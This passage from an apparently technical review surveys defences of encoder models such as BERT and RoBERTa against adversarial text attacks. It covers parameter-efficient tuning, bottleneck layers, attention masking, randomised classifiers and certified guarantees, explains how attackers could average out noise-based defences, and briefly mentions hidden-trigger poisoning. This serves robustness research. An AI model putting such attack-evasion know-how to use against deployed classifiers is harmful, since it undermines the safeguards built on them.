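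ROSE's results are also sensitive to the weight given to each mask. The combined version gives the first-order mask a weight γ of 0.5. The averages in the paper imply these AdvGLUE accuracies for other weights:

| γ | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 60.6 |
| 0.3 | 30.9 | 60.4 |
| 0.5 | 41.1 | 64.3 |
| 0.7 | 35.4 | 60.3 |
| 0.9 | 34.5 | 57.1 |

RoBERTa-base scores below FreeLB's 37.1 with any weight other than 0.5. At 0.9, the mask is nearly the same as the first-order mask, but accuracy is six points lower than the 40.4 that the first-order mask scored on its own. Jiang and colleagues kept the learning rates and thresholds from their main experiments for this test, so settings that suit one mask may not suit a similar one. A developer without labelled adversarial examples would have trouble finding the right combination.

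### Loss surfaces and feature tests

To explain why ROSE works, Jiang and colleagues plotted the loss around the trained models. They chose two random directions in parameter space, scaled each to the size of the parameters, and moved up to a quarter of that length along each. The loss rose more slowly around the ROSE models than around ordinary ones on all four tasks. As with flooding, though, a model whose loss changes little when its weights change may still change its prediction when the text changes. Testing two random directions also reveals little about the worst direction among more than a hundred million.

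The ROSE paper also uses two of Warstadt and colleagues' tests of whether a model prefers linguistic or surface features. One pairs a type of sentence structure, the linguistic feature, with the presence of a particular word, and the other pairs the same structure with sentence length. Over five runs, ROSE models relied on sentence structure more than ordinary models did. This supports the idea that ROSE discourages shortcuts, but the tests cover only two of the 20 available pairings, and Warstadt and colleagues had already found that RoBERTa mostly ignores sentence length.

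A third check, on SST-2, is less informative. The two dropout passes gave different labels for 12.7% of texts over the first 200 steps and for 4.5% over the first 4,000. Jiang and colleagues interpret the drop as growing robustness, but a model also becomes more consistent by learning the task, and they give no figures for ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

### Adapters, LoRA and prompt tuning

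Parameter-efficient methods freeze all or most of the pre-trained model throughout training and train only a small number of parameters. Adapters are small layers inserted into the network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. AdaLoRA varies the rank from one matrix to another. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. Prompt tuning puts learned vectors in front of the text, and prefix-tuning is a version that usually adds them at every layer.

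If overwriting pre-trained weights were the main cause of the weakness, these methods should make encoders much more robust. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, found no such benefit on AdvGLUE. Their averages count the two halves of MNLI separately:

| Training | RoBERTa-base: GLUE | AdvGLUE | RoBERTa-large: GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 88.7 | 36.6 | 91.4 | 55.4 |
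| LoRA | 90.0 | 30.9 | 92.5 | 54.0 |
| AdaLoRA | 89.7 | 30.1 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| Prefix-tuning | 86.9 | 34.7 | 91.4 | 55.3 |
| BitFit | 86.8 | 28.2 | 90.8 | 52.0 |

With RoBERTa-base, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on ordinary text but almost six points worse on AdvGLUE. With RoBERTa-large, the differences were mostly too small to matter. Liu and colleagues chose each model by its accuracy on ordinary validation data, so their settings, unlike ROSE's, can't have been fitted to the adversarial texts.

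Other details make the ranking uncertain. Nearly every AdvGLUE score for the parameter-efficient methods matches a whole number of correct answers on the development set, such as 58 of 148 SST-2 reviews. The paper describes these scores as averages over five runs, but averages would rarely match whole numbers so consistently, so the scores may come from single runs. The paper also lists only one set of learning rates for RoBERTa, from 0.00001 to 0.00003, while LoRA usually needs much higher ones. LoRA's good accuracy on ordinary text suggests that the low rates did little harm there.

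Full fine-tuning again scored higher than LoRA on a set of adversarial reading-comprehension questions, but only because it was better at the task. The adversarial questions lowered RoBERTa-large's F1 score by 9.4 points with both methods, from 92.4 to 83.0 with full fine-tuning and from 90.8 to 81.4 with LoRA.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that parameter-efficient models are more sensitive to disturbances, but it is inconclusive because the disturbance in the proof changes the gradient of the parameters, not the text. One step also relies on the claim that H³ is larger than H for any positive matrix H of second derivatives, which is false even for single numbers, since 0.5³ is 0.125.

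In a more useful experiment, they trained only the top one, three or six layers of RoBERTa-base and froze the rest. These versions scored 36.4, 31.8 and 32.3 on AdvGLUE, compared with 36.6 for the fully trained model. Training one layer matched full fine-tuning on adversarial text, but accuracy on ordinary text was 12 points lower. With RoBERTa-large, every partly frozen version scored at least eight points below the fully trained one on AdvGLUE. Freezing more layers didn't steadily improve AdvGLUE scores for either model.

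### LoRA under live attack and with little data

There is less evidence from live attacks. Turbal and colleagues used LoRA only for models with more than a billion parameters. An extra round of training on a related task raised attack success in 42% of training sequences for Phi-2, 58% for Gemma 2B and 75% for GPT-2 XL, compared with 92% for fully fine-tuned BERT-base. They suggest that LoRA avoids some forgetting because the original weights stay frozen. However, attack success rose in only 50% of sequences for fully fine-tuned GPT-2 large, fewer than for GPT-2 XL with LoRA, so the larger models' size may explain why increases were less common. Without the extra round, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-2 XL with LoRA than against fully fine-tuned GPT-2 large on all three tasks.

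Cohen, Simai and Shaham report in *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) that a 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More reached a more favourable conclusion about LoRA. They studied whether adversarial training on embeddings helps parameter-efficient methods when data is scarce. They trained DeBERTa-v3 on a small part of Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank, and tested it on clean questions and on questions with random word changes.

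| Method | Gain on clean text | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| Adapter | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| All parameters | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters makes the adversarial signal more effective, while full fine-tuning overfits to it. But the gains were largest on clean text in every row, so the gap between clean and noisy accuracy widened. LoRA's 23.6-point gain on clean text suggests that it had learned the task poorly without the extra training. The word changes were also random rather than chosen by an attacker.

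Adversarial training that shifts embeddings barely improved accuracy on text with typos. On BLESS, a test of how two words are related, DeBERTa-v3 with LoRA had an accuracy of 60.7% on inputs with a missing letter without adversarial training and 60.8% with it. A typo can move a word's embeddings far outside the range this training covers. Cohen and colleagues then used the gradient to choose a harmful one-character edit for part of each training batch, which raised accuracy to 65.1%.

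LoRA may protect a model better than full fine-tuning does when an attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found it more robust to this kind of attack, but the result is only weak evidence about robustness to altered test inputs.

### Combining adapters

Small sets of added parameters are also easy to combine. Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, trained one adapter on clean text and another on adversarial examples, then mixed them for each input:

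θ = θ₀ + β·Δ_clean + (1 − β)·Δ_adv

Here θ₀ is the frozen model, each Δ is an adapter's contribution, and β depends on how certain the predictions are. If the model with the clean adapter is confident, β is close to 1. If the model is unsure, the input is more likely to be adversarial, so the other adapter gets more weight.

One test of mixed adapters used RoBERTa on five GLUE tasks, with four word-changing attacks that the defender knew in advance. Average accuracy under attack was 49.7% after training on clean text, 65.6% after training one model on both clean and adversarial text, and 71.4% with mixed adapters. The mixture kept accuracy on clean text at about 92%. A fixed average of the two adapters reached 66.7% under attack, while averaging two separately trained whole models reached 59.8% and cut clean accuracy to 77.1%. Whole models can change in conflicting directions during training,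 whereas the adapters share the same frozen network.

This is a good reason to use adapters when a defence combines several models, but the robustness comes from the adversarial examples. An attacker who knew the rule for β could also search for alterations that make the clean adapter confidently wrong.

### Which parameters change

Results from image models suggest that the choice of parameters matters more than their number. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) updates a scattered selection of fewer than 5% of the weights during adversarial training. It beat LoRA on three image models under every attack tested, while training fewer parameters. On ViT-B, it also beat full adversarial training while training only 3.6% of the parameters, and on the other two models it came within about a point of full adversarial training. The paper attributes this to a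 reduction in robust overfitting.

The best choice can also vary with the task. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found that making small changes in the attention layers outperformed the average method by 57.5% on Caltech-256 and 34.6% on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, but had no such advantage on the simpler CIFAR datasets.

Researchers don't agree on which parameters of an encoder to train. ROSE freezes the ones that react most to small disturbances. *I-GUARD* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) does nearly the reverse. It looks for the parameters responsible for adversarial errors and fine-tunes only those. Both could be right, because ROSE trains on ordinary text and is meant to prevent harmful changes, while I-GUARD repairs a model that already makes the errors.

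Changing the output layer may improve robustness without freezing any weights. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* removes the classifier that standard fine-tuning adds and instead has the model fill in a missing word after the text, as it did in pre-training. Across five datasets, this raised performance under word substitutions by an average of 8% over standard fine-tuning.

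Running ROSE with a random mask of the same size at each step could separate the effect of freezing parameters from the effect of choosing them well. Jiang and colleagues don't report this experiment. If the random mask worked as well, ROSE's sensitivity scores would be unnecessary, and its gains would come from making smaller or noisier updates.

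## Changes to the architecture

Some defences add a component to the encoder or replace one. Researchers have tried an extra layer before the classifier, masks in the attention layers, trained vectors at each layer's input, and a random mixture of classifiers in place of a single one. Most of these changes raise accuracy under live attack, but the papers that introduced them report no AdvGLUE scores. *IM-BERT* is an exception, reporting a gain of 5.4 points on AdvGLUE. A defence can defeat live attacks just by making adversarial examples harder to find, so those results leave open whether the model is more robust.

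### A bottleneck before the classifier

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, put an extra layer between BERT-base's output and the classifier. It compresses the 768 numbers that represent a text into a vector T of 100 or 200 numbers, which has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. Training minimises

L = L_CE + β · D_KL[P(T|X) ‖ Q(T)]

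L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss. P(T|X) is the distribution of T for a text X, and Q(T) is a normal distribution that approximates the distribution of T across all texts. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far P(T|X) differs from Q(T). Its average over texts is an upper bound on the mutual information between X and T, so lowering it limits how much information T can contain about the text.

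The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how much the divergence adds to the loss. Suppose Q has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for one of the numbers in T. If a text gives that number a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5, which adds 0.05 to the loss. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 is more informative and adds 0.23. The layer therefore keeps information only if it lowers the cross-entropy loss by more than the divergence adds.

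InfoBERT also limits information, but it does so in each word's embedding, before BERT takes context into account. Zhang and colleagues tried their layer at different depths, and accuracy on both clean and attacked text improved the higher they placed it.

They trained each model with three random seeds and let the attacks change at most 15% of the words:

| Dataset | Clean: ordinary | Clean: bottleneck | TextFooler: ordinary | TextFooler: bottleneck | BERT-ATTACK: ordinary | BERT-ATTACK: bottleneck |
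|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.2% | 93.3% | 25.3% | 37.6% | 20.7% | 32.9% |
| AG News | 94.5% | 94.2% | 9.1% | 68.6% | 13.3% | 60.7% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.8% | 52.2% | 0.1% | 38.7% |

Without the 15% limit, accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler rose from 5.6% to 21.1%. Adding FreeLB to the bottleneck raised accuracy further, especially on IMDB, where it reached 64.3% under TextFooler.

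The bottleneck's lead over other defences is much smaller than its lead over ordinary BERT. Zhang and colleagues compared it with PGD, FreeLB, SMART, TAVAT and InfoBERT. Under TextFooler, it beat the best of these five by three to four points on each dataset, though the IMDB figures come from only 200 reviews. Under BERT-ATTACK, PGD slightly outperformed it on AG News, as did TAVAT on IMDB. The comparison also depends on how well each of the other defences was tuned. Under TextFooler on AG News, FreeLB reached 13.6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 31.6% in Li, Xu and colleagues' tests. PGD reached 59.0% in Zhang's tests and 24.8% in Li and Xu's.

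Zhang and colleagues believe that the bottleneck layer removes the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. But the loss rewards features for predicting the label, whether or not they survive an attack. In the example with 10,000 weak features, their average predicts the label 99% of the time. That average is a single number, so it would use little of the layer's capacity, and an attacker could still reverse it.

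Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the words that express sentiment contributed to the correct answer on altered reviews. The contribution was −7.9% for ordinary BERT and 4.6% for BERT with the bottleneck. However, as they acknowledge, this measure rises with accuracy by definition, so it can't show why the model became more accurate.

### Masked links in the attention layers

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding*, try to stop a model from relying on a few keywords. An attention layer mixes the words' vectors in proportions given by softmax(QKᵀ/√d). Q and K are matrices computed from the layer's input, and d is a scaling constant. Adversarial self-attention adds a mask μ:

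softmax(QKᵀ/√d + μ)

Each entry of μ is either 0, which leaves the link between two words unchanged, or −∞, which cuts it. The softmax then redistributes the cut link's weight among the remaining links. For example, if a word's scores for three others are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cutting the first link changes the weights to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. In the review phrase "a smile on your face", the mask cuts the link from "on" to "smile", and "on" attends mainly to "your" instead.

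A small added network in each layer chooses the mask for each text. It tries to maximise

D[p(y|x), p(y|x, μ)] − τ‖μ‖

D measures how much the mask changes the model's prediction, ‖μ‖ counts the links cut, and τ sets the penalty for each cut. (The paper prints a plus sign before τ, which would reward cutting more links and contradict the paper's description.) The model learns to minimise D as well as its ordinary loss, so that it gives the same answer when links are cut. A component that reverses the sign of the gradient lets one backward pass train both the mask and the model. On texts of 512 word pieces, training takes about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

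Wu and colleagues tested the method on fixed sets of difficult examples, including HellaSwag and PAWS-QQP. PAWS-QQP consists of question pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The tests did not include live attacks or AdvGLUE. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy.

| Training | PAWS-QQP | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 39.7% |
| Random links cut | 86.1% | 40.5% |
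| Links with the highest weights cut | 84.6% | 39.9% |
| SMART | 85.8% | 38.2% |
| FreeLB | 86.3% | 39.6% |
| Adversarial self-attention | 87.7% | 40.8% |

Cutting links at random produced 4.4 of the 6.0 points gained on PAWS-QQP and 0.8 of the 1.1 gained on HellaSwag. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training with incomplete attention, and finding the most harmful links adds little. The remaining 1.6 points on PAWS-QQP are about as large as the variation between runs. Cutting the links with the highest weights did worse than cutting random ones, which suggests that a high attention weight is a poor guide to what a model depends on.

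On ANLI, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 50.4% for BERT-base and from 57.6% to 58.2% for DeBERTa-large. The PAWS-QQP result is reasonable evidence that the method reduces reliance on shared words, but it doesn't show whether the method helps against synonym swaps or typos.

### Trained vectors in front of a frozen encoder

*PlugAT* (Zheng, Bao et al., 2022) starts with an already fine-tuned BERT and leaves its weights unchanged. It places 40 trained vectors in front of the text. Five enter at the embedding layer and pass through the whole network like extra words. For the other 35, each layer replaces the previous layer's set with its own. This resembles prefix-tuning, but *PlugAT* trains the vectors on adversarially shifted embeddings. It trains 9.9 million parameters, compared with 109 million for the full model.

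PlugAT also rejects shifts that would make the model worse on the original text. It estimates the harm as −∇L(X)·∇L(X′), where ∇L(X) and ∇L(X′) are the gradients of the loss on the original text X and the shifted text X′. If the value is positive, learning from the shifted text would raise the loss on the original, so PlugAT returns to the previous shift. Removing this check lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 from 92.6% to 91.5% but raised accuracy under TextFooler from 20.8% to 21.5%.

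Under TextFooler on SST-2, accuracy was 4.9% for ordinary BERT, 16.5% for PGD, 18.3% for InfoBERT and 20.8% for PlugAT. On IMDB, PlugAT raised accuracy from 12.2% to 36.1% and PGD raised it to 34.5%. PlugAT's leads over PGD are within the sampling error, and PGD did better under TextBugger on SST-2. PlugAT has a clearer advantage in speed, training four to six times as fast as PGD.

If the gain is real, a fine-tuned BERT still has some of what it needs to resist these attacks, because adding 40 vectors per layer recovers some resistance without changing the model's weights. This would count against the strongest version of the forgetting claim, which is that fine-tuning erases everything the model needs to resist them.

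Vectors trained on SST-2 also worked in a BERT fine-tuned on IMDB. Accuracy under TextFooler was 34.0%, almost as high as with vectors trained on IMDB. With IMDB vectors in a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, it was only 10.3%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the two datasets are similar enough for the defence to carry over. The vectors could also have a more general effect, such as changing the model's confidence, which live attacks alone can't rule out.

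### A random mixture of classifiers

Where the other designs try to improve a model's features, Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, aim to mislead the attacker. They observe that most black-box attacks submit many versions of a text and assume that the model stays the same throughout. SHIELD keeps the encoder frozen and replaces its classifier with five small ones, called heads. Their scores ỹ_j combine as follows:

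ŷ = (1/K) Σ_j α_j w_j ỹ_j, where α = softmax((w + g)/τ)

K is the number of heads. The weights w depend on the text, g is random noise redrawn for every query, and τ controls how strongly the mixture favours a single head. Training also pushes the heads to respond to different words. When an attacker deletes "tedious" from a review, the probability can therefore change because the word mattered or because the mixture shifted towards another head.

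SHIELD adds about 8% to BERT's parameters and hardly changes its performance on clean text. Le and colleagues tested it with 14 live attacks on film reviews, hate speech and clickbait headlines, and SHIELD improved accuracy under attack in 154 of 168 comparisons. These figures may be somewhat high, because they chose τ by performance under two of the attacks and reported the best single model on the test set.

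One of the attacks, the paraphrase network SCPN, uses fixed templates and doesn't search step by step, so it tests where the gain comes from. The table averages Le and colleagues' results for BERT and RoBERTa over the three datasets.

| Attack | How it searches | Before | With SHIELD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 24.0% | 54.8% | 30.8 |
| BERT-ATTACK | Greedy | 21.8% | 49.3% | 27.5 |
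| SememePSO | Swarm | 40.0% | 46.8% | 6.8 |
| SCPN | Fixed templates | 31.0% | 33.3% | 2.3 |

We would expect this pattern if SHIELD mainly disrupts the attack's search. A greedy attack depends on a single ranking of the words, so a few misleading model outputs can ruin it. A swarm search tries many versions in parallel and can recover from a bad choice. The comparison isn't conclusive, because paraphrases differ from word swaps in other ways, and some change the correct label. Still, better features should have helped by more than two points against paraphrases.

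### Defences that only hinder the search

Raina and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only a model's confidence. They divided the scores of a fine-tuned DeBERTa-base by a temperature far below 1, which pushed the predicted label's probability close to 1 in nearly every case. The predicted label itself stayed the same for every possible text, so all the model's adversarial examples remained. Even so, accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes reviews rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under a character-changing attack. PGD and FreeLB reached only about 20% under TextFooler in the same test.

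A gain of more than 35 points is therefore possible without correcting a single error. Most of the apparent gain disappeared once the attacker rescaled the scores. Making the model extremely unsure raised accuracy under TextFooler by only three points. A bottleneck is more likely to lower confidence than to raise it, so distorted confidence does not obviously explain Zhang and colleagues' results. But if their layer also draws T at random when it classifies a text, the noise could mislead a greedy attack.

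Noise alone can be an effective defence against existing attacks. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvFooler, which adds a little random noise to the input of every layer each time the model classifies a text, in order to confuse attackers. Although AdvFooler needs no training, it came close to the best defences under live attack on two datasets.

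In the review "A tedious film with a clumsy script", deleting "tedious" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.58 and deleting "clumsy" lowers it to 0.71, so the attack should rank "tedious" first. If noise gives each probability a standard deviation of 0.1, the attack ranks the two words in the wrong order about 18% of the time. In a long review, where many words have similar scores, the ranking becomes much less reliable.

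An attacker who knows about the noise can average it out by submitting each version 25 times, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.02. The attacker then almost never confuses the two words, but needs 25 times as many queries. That could stop an attacker whose access is limited or costs money, but not one who finds texts that fool a copy of an ordinary BERT and submits only those.

Repeating a query to SHIELD could help an attacker, although Le and colleagues argue that it reveals nothing new because the same text always gets the same heads. The weights w stay the same for a given text, but the noise g varies. An attacker could average out the noise and use the consistent answers that remain to guide a search. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, tests without adaptive attackers are of very limited use. There seems to be no published attack designed specifically for SHIELD.

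AdvGLUE would be a useful test for these defences because its texts are fixed, so a defence that works only by disrupting an attacker's search should not raise a model's score. An unchanged score would therefore suggest that the defence works this way, although a higher score would not prove that the model has better features.

Newer defences also rely on randomness. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) combines random changes to the input with masked words, and reports two- to threefold improvements over other defences on its main robustness measures. *MaskPure* (2024) hides random parts of a text and fills them in again before classification, and reports better results than recent defences that use adversarial training. Both need testing against attackers who average the results of repeated queries.

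### Guarantees from interval bounds

A certified defence avoids the problem of weak attacks by proving that no alteration in a defined set can change the model's answer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lists the allowed replacements for every word. The typical IMDB review then has about 10³¹ possible versions, far too many to test one by one, so the paper uses a method called interval bound propagation to calculate a range that must contain the model's output for all of them.

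For example, "tedious" might have the embedding (0.4, 0.5) and two allowed replacements, at (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4). The smallest box containing all three points spans 0.3 to 0.6 in the first coordinate, x₁, and 0.4 to 0.7 in the second, x₂. If the model computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and labels a review negative when the score is above zero, the score for any point in the box is between 2.5 and 4.6. The lower bound is above zero, so no allowed replacement can change the label.

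The real words score 3.2, 3.7 and 3.4, so the calculated range is much wider than necessary. The lowest score in the box belongs to the corner (0.3, 0.4), which matches no word. In a deeper network, each layer's range becomes the input to the next, and the excess builds up. Jia and colleagues reduce this excess by training the model to lower the worst loss that the bounds allow. When an adversary chose the word replacements, their models reached 75% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on altered texts.

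Those models were small networks, not BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and got no usable result, because the bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### Guarantees from voting

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) obtains a robustness guarantee using only the model's outputs. It randomly replaces words in a text with related words, classifies many such versions, and returns the most common label. An attacker who swaps a word for a synonym changes how likely each random version is, but only slightly if the two words have nearly the same list of related words.

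For each word x, let q_x be the smallest share of its list that also appears in the list of any allowed synonym. If an attacker can change up to R words, the vote for any label can shift by at most

q_X = 1 − (the product of the R smallest values of q_x)

The guarantee holds if

g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) − 2q_X > 0

where y is the correct label and y_B is the runner-up. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the correct label loses q_X and the runner-up gains it.

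Suppose only "tedious" and "clumsy" have allowed synonyms, with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.8. The product of the overlaps is 0.72, so q_X is 1 − 0.72, or 0.28. If 85% of the random versions are classified as negative and 15% as positive, the difference between the shares is 0.70. Subtracting twice q_X leaves 0.14, which is above zero, so no allowed swap can change the answer. With shares of 75% and 25%, the result is −0.06, so SAFER can't guarantee the answer, though the review may still be safe. Because SAFER estimates the shares from a sample, even a guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, for example 1%.

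Long texts need almost complete overlap. With 20 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.95 for each, q_X is 0.64, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. SAFER increases the overlap by linking words through chains of synonyms and giving each word a list of up to 100 linked words. If a linked group has fewer than 100 words, all its members share one list, and swapping one for another does not affect the vote.

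Longer lists make guarantees easier to obtain but add less closely related words. With a small network on IMDB, raising the limit from 20 to 100 words increased the share of reviews with a correct, guaranteed answer from 65.6% to 81.2% and barely affected clean accuracy. With a limit of 1,000, clean accuracy fell to 67.5%. The 2022 paper on causal intervention reported a larger loss of clean accuracy at other settings, where SAFER gained some robustness but fell from 96% to 82% in clean accuracy.

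With BERT, SAFER guaranteed correct answers on 87.35% of IMDB reviews, while TextFooler cut an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. Ye and colleagues conclude that SAFER's accuracy under the corresponding attack must be at least 87.35%, but this is true only if the attack uses SAFER's synonym list. Synonyms on that list must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler's usual threshold is 0.7, so some of TextFooler's replacements would probably fall outside the guarantee.

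Neither kind of guarantee covers typos, paraphrases or distractions. Typos such as "bybble" are not on any synonym list, paraphrases change the order or number of words, and distractions add text. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) extends interval bounds to typos, but only for listed character substitutions in models that read text character by character.

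Jia et al. and Ye et al. published their papers before AdvGLUE came out, so neither paper includes a score on it. Even a synonym list that covered every replacement made by TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and CompAttack would apply to only 1,613 of AdvGLUE's 4,978 test texts. The list would also have to include bad replacements such as "smaller" for "less", and a longer list makes a guarantee harder to prove for any model.
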